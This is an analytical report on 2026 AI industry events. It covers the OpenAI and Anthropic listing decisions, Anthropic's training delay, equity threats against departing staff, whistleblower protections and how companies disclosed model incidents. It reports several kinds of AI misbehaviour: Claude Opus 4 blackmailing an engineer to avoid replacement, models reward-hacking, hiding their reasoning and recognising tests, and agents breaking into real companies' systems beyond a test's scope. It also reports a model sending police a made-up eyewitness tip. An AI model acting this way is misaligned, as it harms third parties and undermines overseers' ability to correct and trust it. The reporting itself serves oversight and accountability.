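Sceptics told Hindustan Times that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to wait, because both faced growing computing costs while competing for business customers. The timing partly supports this in OpenAI's case. In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had already told staff that it "will be a public company in 2027", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Friar said the date could be earlier if the business did well enough, and that the money OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility. In June, the company had said it might wait because some things were easier to do while private.

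OpenAI was expected to list in 2027 before Altman gave safety as the reason for waiting. However, the July incidents happened before Friar spoke and may have influenced the plan, even though her reported remarks were about money. Altman also went further than Friar by ruling out a listing in 2026. Safety concerns may have led OpenAI to rule out a 2026 listing that was already unlikely.

Later news made the financial explanation more plausible. In November OpenAI raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round that could reach $20 billion. It had reportedly wanted at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. On 4 December a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets pushed down most AI companies' shares. Media reports put its third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and Anthropic's at $17 billion, according to *Anthropic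 Aktie*, an article on the German portal aktiencheck.de. A company with disappointing sales may prefer to delay its listing until it can show investors better figures. But Altman may not have known in September how the rest of the year would go.

Of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI, $35 billion depends on the company either going public, reportedly by the end of 2028, or achieving artificial general intelligence. A listing in 2027 would still meet that deadline, so delaying it by a year would postpone the money but not forfeit it. The delay also makes employees wait longer to sell their stock freely, so they would normally benefit from an earlier listing unless they expected a poor price. The public evidence fits a mixture of safety and financial motives, and OpenAI would probably have made the same choice for either reason.

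### Anthropic's training delay and release pause

Anthropic announced its most expensive safety measures 11 days after going public. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, WPXI reports.

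Anthropic planned to use the time to move more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related work. It was also building computing systems to prevent theft of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model processes information. It had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to develop more powerful ones.

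Amodei called the delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing releases probably costs more in the short term than postponing a large training run, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. The loss should still be far below the roughly $8 billion that Anthropic earns in six weeks, since its existing models remain on sale. Postponing the training run could offset part of the cost by freeing some of Anthropic's scarce computing capacity for paying customers, though there is no evidence that this was a reason for the delay.

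Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The 2022 decision is a good example. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure may compel its choices in ways that aren't obvious.

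Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could use up half its lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the training run can use what the researchers learn in that time. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

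In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI system and slows the process by which each one helps to build the next. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

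Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, so it has a high standard for what counts as a useful delay. Its forecast also covers only timing and doesn't account for what more than 100 people could achieve by working on safety for six weeks, such as finding a fault in the next model or preventing the theft of its weights. But if continued research recovers most of the lost time, the delay will also harm Anthropic's competitive position less than Amodei's comparison implies.

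The jump in Anthropic's shares that day had possible causes besides the index funds' purchases. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated alert, listed the delay as bad news for the shares and a higher revenue estimate as good news. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed the rise to a recovery in AI stocks, after Anthropic's had fallen 26.5% in the four days following its listing. The shares closed at $126 on 4 December, so the delay had not deterred investors.

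Anthropic's founders made these decisions while nearly all of their wealth was in its stock. They could not have counted on the share price rising, and the company had already disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month, when bad news could have lowered the price it got for its shares. This is the best evidence so far that people with very large stakes will accept a commercial cost for safety, but the cost was modest for a company of Anthropic's size. In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can still spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI worse.

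### Staff fears about unreleased models

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

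The sources had two main technical concerns. The first was that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat because it rewards them for passing tests. This resembles the GPT-4o problem, but a more capable model can learn to get around its safeguards as well as to please people. The second was that models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Extra testing time is less useful if a model can fool the tests.

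Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report did not name these employees or include executives' response to that charge. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies, and Axios may have heard mostly from the worried ones. Their fears are evidence of how some insiders see their leaders' priorities, but accounts of the report do not describe executives forcing through a release for money.

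Still, the sources probably had little to gain financially from raising safety concerns, since many employees at both companies own stock. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in premarket trading that day. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* linked the fall to worries about spending on AI, so the report of their concerns may not have contributed to it.

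OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had already delayed pretraining when it said it might hold back models even when that was expensive. The delay therefore can't have been a response to the article.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would mean giving up revenue from selling them, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer can use an unreleased model to write code and speed up its research, which helps it compete even if no customer pays for the model. Another option was to offer the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That would bring in some revenue and expose fewer people to the risks, although researchers warned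 that testing and using the models inside the company is dangerous too.

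## How stock affects whether employees speak out or leave

The employees who described their fears to Axios in November 2026 did so anonymously. Employees who speak openly can lose their jobs, and at an AI company they may also lose stock worth many times their salary. How much they could lose depends on how much of their stock has vested and what the company can still do to vested stock.

### What a critic stands to lose

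An employee who resigns with $4 million in vested stock and $2 million unvested normally forfeits the $2 million, whether they leave in protest or for a better job. Unvested stock therefore discourages leaving more than it discourages criticism from inside the company, although an internal critic also loses the $2 million if the company dismisses them.

An employee who leaves with $4 million in vested stock should be able to keep it. But a company that can cancel vested stock can make former staff choose between the money and their freedom to criticise the company. A private company can get nearly the same result by excluding them from tender offers, which leaves them with $4 million on paper but no practical way to spend it. This threat is much weaker at a listed company, where former staff can sell on the stock market once any lock-up has ended.

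Stock can influence former employees without any threat. Owning it gives them a reason to hope their old employer is behaving well, even though a single critic rarely moves the share price much. Some owners still speak out, such as Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who publicly argues that AI labs are overvalued. He told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI stock was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He had also just founded a company, so he may have had something to gain from the attention.

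In December 2025, OpenAI removed its vesting cliff, the time new employees had to work before any of their stock vested. As a result, unvested stock has less influence on whether its newest staff speak out or leave. The company had already cut the wait from twelve months to six that April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff that ending the wait should encourage new employees to take risks.

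Under the old rule, the timing of a dismissal mattered a great deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, says the company dismissed him in 2024 shortly before his first stock was due to vest. He had sent the board a memo about weak security and had declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling for the board to resign. By his account, OpenAI offered him stock worth close to $1 million if he signed its exit papers, and he refused. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he shared a document only after removing the confidential material.

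### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been using vested stock to stop former employees from criticising it. The company's documents required people who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested profit participation units.

A general release is usually a promise not to sue. OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Signers could not acknowledge that this agreement existed, according to a passage from Vox's first report that Willison reprinted. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested stock.

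The follow-up report by Vox drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, although the underlying rule allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested stock was "egregious and unusual".

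Most people signed. One who refused and sought legal advice then received papers with a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

On 18 May, the day after the first report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. On 22 May, Vox published documents that executives had signed.

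| Document | What it said | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the company that held staff stock, April 2023 | OpenAI could cancel vested stock if a leaver did not sign a release within 60 days, reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero, and choose who took part in tender offers | Sam Altman |
| Separation letter | Leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people |
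| Exit agreement | Leavers kept their vested stock in return for lifelong silence | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Altman's signatures make him responsible for the clauses, but they don't prove that he had read them, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge. The company as a whole is more likely to have known about them, because its representatives were citing the stock rule to departing employees that spring.

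Altman may well be right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested stock, but cancellations are a poor measure of the harm, because a company doesn't have to carry out its threat if nearly everyone signs.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to CNBC. It also promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the agreement was mutual and OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. Some of the emails to former employees said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it.

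Anthropic, like OpenAI, has used non-disparagement agreements. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign secret ones, though he knew of no case in which it had withheld vested stock. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, was removing them, and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

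### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as it tried to build AGI. He told OpenAI that he would not sign its exit agreement because he thought the policy was unethical. This put stock worth about $2 million at risk, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), and Kokotajlo estimated that the stock made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

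He kept the stock because OpenAI dropped its threat the following month. The refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, since he and his wife made the decision expecting it to cost them most of what they owned. He gained only the freedom to criticise OpenAI, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing much of what had worried him.

### Former employees' access to share sales

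OpenAI's promise in May not to cancel vested stock did not guarantee that former staff could sell it. In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could each sell up to $2 million, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former staff typically sold months later than current staff, and OpenAI excluded those who had joined competitors.

OpenAI changed its stock sale rules in June, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current and former employees now have the same sales limit, and people who work for competitors can take part. OpenAI also promised not to use a clause that let it buy back a former employee's stock at "fair market value" whenever it chose.

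Current employees still come first when people want to sell more stock than investors will buy. Suppose current staff offer $900 million of stock and former staff offer $600 million, but investors will take only $1 billion. If current staff sell everything they offered, former staff can sell $100 million, a sixth of what they wanted. The rule gives anyone who needs cash a reason to stay until after the next sale, whether or not they criticize the company.

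The looser rules applied to the SoftBank sale in late 2024. Fortune noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, might now be able to sell any OpenAI stock they still owned.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements often let employees raise their concerns only with the company that may be causing the problem. The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

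- Allow criticism about risks, and never punish it by interfering with vested stock or other vested benefits.
- Create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Never retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

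The commitment on criticism mentions only vested benefits. A company could keep it and still let a critic lose millions in unvested stock.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the seven who had left. Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign openly, worked at Google DeepMind and said he had no particular warning about his current or former employers. Either fear of losing stock or fear of losing a job could explain the anonymity at OpenAI.

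The commitment on confidential information drew the strongest objection. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection but argued that this version would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they thought it right. Product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and safety staff would learn less. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her views on launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a safety researcher can object to launches and keep colleagues' trust, but publishing a secret is a much bigger step. Achiam's concern is a good reason to build a trusted channel to regulators, so that staff rarely need to go public.

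Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, was soon representing 15 former OpenAI employees. He told Gazetteer SF that he was considering "every legal option", including a lawsuit.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting violations and required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the SEC, so the complaint had a firmer legal basis than a general objection to non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make these reports.

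Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many dangerous decisions about AI are legal. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power over the matter. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

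SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not cover an engineer outside the safety teams who finds a problem, or a safety researcher who goes to a journalist. A fault like GPT-4o's flattery would probably fall below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. The law forbids retaliation but does not change the ordinary terms of a stock grant, so an employee who resigns in protest still loses any unvested stock.

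### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had been there four months, and employees had to stay six before any stock vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

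Coxon left two months before a large payment, which is strong evidence that he meant what he said, because someone mainly interested in money would have had good reason to wait until November. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of his grant, which is not public. If it was $4 million over four years, he gave up $500,000 that would have vested after six months, and the chance to earn the rest. An experienced AI researcher can often make up such a loss by joining another company, but in November Coxon was still working out what to do next.

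Coxon also kept his stock in OpenAI. At a Stanford event that month, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he had not given it up. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV. He said he would donate the money if he thought that would change anything, and accepted that doing so would give him more moral credibility. He has not disclosed how much stock he owns.

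Coxon's stock makes some of his claims more suspect than others. He would probably lose money if his warnings led governments to slow the whole industry, so he has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the general danger. But he could gain if he persuaded customers or researchers to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, so his comparisons between the two companies deserve more caution. He criticised both, though, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. That statement is easier to believe because it weakened his own case.

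Giving up money is weak evidence that a person is right. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic safety employee who offered to give up an entire equity stake, appears as sincere as Coxon but was working at the company that Coxon left. They can't both be right about whether working there does more good than harm. Coxon told the Stanford audience that he was unsure he had made the right decision, might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and might go back.

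His claims need to be checked separately. He told Axios that models often detect when someone is testing them, which researchers can investigate by reading the models' reasoning and varying the tests. His fear that Anthropic will cut corners is a prediction about how people will act under pressure, and his experience working there gives it some weight. At Stanford he also said that AI companies give only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep their staff from leaving. As a pretraining researcher, he may not be well placed to know leaders' motives. Anthropic's six-week training delay doesn't settle the question, because a company could delay training to keep its staff.

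### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

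The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak argued that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who works with an outside evaluator might break an information rule while doing what they believe the job requires. To judge whether OpenAI acted fairly, outsiders would need to know what information the three shared, what their instructions were, and how the company had treated similar breaches by staff whose work was less awkward for the company. SB 53 may offer little help here, because METR is a private nonprofit and the law protects only reports made to public authorities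 and certain people inside the company.

It is unclear what happened to the researchers' stock. If OpenAI kept its 2024 promise, they still own any stock that had vested. They would normally have lost any unvested stock, unless they reached a separate agreement with the company.

The dismissals could make colleagues more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee with $3 million in unvested stock might have thought that speaking up carried a 1% chance of dismissal. If the news raises that estimate to 5%, the expected cost of speaking up rises by $120,000.

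### Critics who stay silent

There is almost no public record of employees who stay quiet because of their stock. Suppose 300 people leave a company, 30 of them have serious concerns about safety, and 29 of those 30 sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The public hears from one critic and may conclude that hardly anyone was worried, when one in ten was. The best-known cases, such as Kokotajlo's and Coxon's, involve people who were unusually willing to give up money, so they are a poor guide to how a typical employee responds.

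Employees may also stay silent for reasons other than fear of losing their stock. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, signed its exit agreement and later sold all her OpenAI stock to avoid a conflict of interest. She wrote in 2024 that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that she had probably never realised OpenAI could take the stock back. But she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise AI companies openly. She thought the main reasons were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over researchers and their colleagues, and a wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

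In May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from a restriction on criticising the company, which provides a rough test of how much the threat to their stock had mattered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, says the restriction had covered hundreds of former employees. If the threat had been the main obstacle, many of them might have spoken out once it was gone. Seven former employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter within two weeks, though one of them, Kokotajlo, had never accepted the restriction. Others had spoken out before the release. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher, published her concerns the day before.

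Few people publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them, but the others may have been released too. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox reports, said that around half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand all later told her they had been released. Jeremy Schlatter, an early employee, said nothing publicly at first because he thought he was still forbidden to acknowledge that the agreement had existed.

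The small response suggests that the threat to vested stock was not the only thing keeping people quiet. But the test is weak, because confidentiality agreements remained in force and many former employees still owned stock they could sell only when OpenAI arranged a sale.

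## What companies say in public about model behaviour

When employees stay quiet, outsiders have to rely on what AI companies choose to publish. Some people distrust these publications because they think a company will play down its models' misbehaviour to protect its valuation. Others think warnings of danger are a kind of advertising, because they imply that a product that might threaten humanity is very powerful.

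In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, which means bending government rules to suit a company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the attack but judged that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it".

The two explanations predict different behaviour:

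| | If companies play danger down | If warnings are advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They report late, often after someone else has found out | They report early, especially near launches and fundraising |
| Wording | They use vague terms and blame ordinary mistakes | They dwell on how capable the model was |
| Audience | They tell investors and customers least | They tell investors and customers most |

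Each view could be right about a different danger. Talk of a future superintelligence makes a company's products sound impressive, while a report that its current model broke into a stranger's database is mostly embarrassing. Some warnings may also be sincere and still attract customers, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where being candid would cost the company money.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

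In September 2026, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that devoted about 80 of the 261 pages in its main body to risk factors and 48 to describing the business (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risk factors. The version Anthropic made public on 26 October had 93 pages of risk factors out of 335.

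The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence of candour. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that did not have to discuss human extinction, used 50,400 words. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Many pages of Anthropic's section cover ordinary business problems such as computing contracts and keeping staff.

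Anthropic's S-1 filing contains unusual risk disclosures. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also wrote that its models do a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine, that models may recognise its tests, and that it may discover some of their abilities only after release.

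A company that wanted investors to think its models were under control would not volunteer all of this. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose existential risks if systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized" or allowed too much autonomy, but it did not specify who might misuse them or allow that autonomy. It was more direct about smaller dangers. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it wrote that "our AI models may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The warnings are therefore clearer about harm to Anthropic's business, which a prospectus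 is meant to disclose, than about harm to everyone.

Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. The six-week training delay it announced 11 days after listing supports him on this point. Investors who expect few sacrifices will pay more for the shares, so this understatement fits a financial motive better than the vague language about extinction does.

A system card can be far more specific than the prospectus, whose phrase "resembling blackmail" gives investors neither the scenario nor the rate. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked for a fictional company. The model could read emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described its replacement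 as sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options.

Staff have been blunter. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He considered the risk from current models low. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Readers can't tell from "could" how high these estimates are, because the word would also fit a one-in-a-million chance.

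Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors safety work was "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain, but did not say how much it spent. Earlier that month, the company had made a partial figure public. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

### Liability and publicity rules

US law gives a company strong reasons to include frightening warnings in a prospectus, whether or not it believes them. Adding a warning costs almost nothing, but investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or an important omission, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A missing warning could cost the company billions of dollars.

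A warning can also mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a US appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Facebook on these grounds. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, and the shareholders alleged that it knew this had already happened on a large scale. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to tell investors that its models had broken into real systems and might do so again.

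The SEC can also influence the wording of a prospectus. During its review, SEC staff may ask a company to support its claims or say more about its risks, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic submitted its prospectus confidentially on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before publishing it. Outsiders can't tell which of its warnings came from Anthropic's researchers, its lawyers or the SEC.

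The same liability encourages bland language. Nobody can prove that the chance of extinction is 10% or 25%, so a company would find either number much harder to defend than a statement that AI "could" cause extinction.

Publicity rules also make companies' statements blander, because they restrict how a company promotes its shares outside the prospectus before it lists. Anthropic (2026) announced its June submission in a short notice under one of these rules, saying little more than that it might go public and had not set the price or number of shares. When the Los Angeles Times sought comment on the prospectus in October for *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic declined, citing the same rules.

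Anthropic was evidently still willing to discuss danger in public under these rules. While the SEC was reviewing its draft, Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for slower AI development, and Hubinger wrote publicly about extinction. The company's refusal to answer questions about the prospectus therefore owed more to legal caution than to a general policy of silence.

Securities law is also a poor way to make companies report incidents that are small relative to their value. It protects investors, so a company mainly has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. If an AI agent did $5 million of damage to a small business, the loss would ruin the business but equal only about 0.0003% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. OpenAI is still private and has no public prospectus.

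### How long companies took to report incidents

A company may report an incident late because it was slow to notice, which suggests poor monitoring, or because it knew and kept quiet. Only the second is evidence that it plays down its models' misbehaviour.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, but did not name a culprit. OpenAI took responsibility five days later in a joint statement with Hugging Face, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was likely to look for the source.

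OpenAI was much slower to disclose that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it waited at least two months to tell the government. If it found out only in September, its monitoring was poor.

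OpenAI provides the clearest case of silence. Its agents hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, and the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters did, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

Anthropic's incidents are easier to date because the company published more of the timeline. The first two rows below are about tests of its models' hacking skills.

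| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a fourth organisation's system | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Claude misused government and other websites | Before late September | Late September | 9 October |

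The first group of cases took more than three months to come to light, but Anthropic published its findings six days after discovering them. It had told its testing partner and begun contacting the victims on 27 July, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026). Two of the organisations had not noticed the breaches. Anthropic could probably have kept those two cases quiet, at least for a while, and it was preparing to list on the stock market. An employee with the average holding of nearly $44 million would have lost about $440,000 if the listing price had been 1% lower. Anthropic's decision to publish anyway is good evidence against a simple policy of concealment.

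The timing still made some people suspicious. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, asked why Anthropic had disclosed an old incident just after OpenAI's break-in. Anthropic replied that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had prompted it to check its own records. This explanation is plausible, because Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July and found all three cases the next day. But it implies that nobody at Anthropic had noticed a model breaking into real companies until a rival admitted to something similar. Disclosure also posed less risk to Anthropic's reputation by then, since OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity.

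Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed a batch that included the January incident. Staff found that batch while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other cases as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The October cases were mostly minor. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the police disclosed this on the same day as Anthropic. The Trump administration said that day that it now requires AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents, so a prompt notice after that date may simply mean that a company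 is following the rules.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

Anthropic first blamed the break-ins mostly on the way the tests were set up. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they break into a simulated system to find hidden information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake involving Irregular, its testing partner, left a connection open. In July the company called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The harness is the software that runs the model during a test.

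But the facts Anthropic published at the time did not fit this explanation very well. Claude Opus 4.7 had come across a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. At some point it recognised that the system was probably real but carried on, in some runs reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. Another model also realised it had reached a real company, and stopped. The mistake in the setup explains how both models got online, but not why only one of them stopped.

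Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In October Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had walked the letter back by then.

On 31 August Anthropic gave a different explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now saw two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, as well as a failure of security. It said it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so it already knew about them when it blamed the test setup in July.

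Anthropic's first explanation, a badly configured test, protected its product, because customers can forgive that more easily than a model that reasons its way to attacking strangers. This is only weak evidence that the company was playing down the problem. It had studied the incidents for less than a week when it gave that explanation in July, it published the facts that undermined its account, and it corrected the account within five weeks. It also asked METR to investigate.

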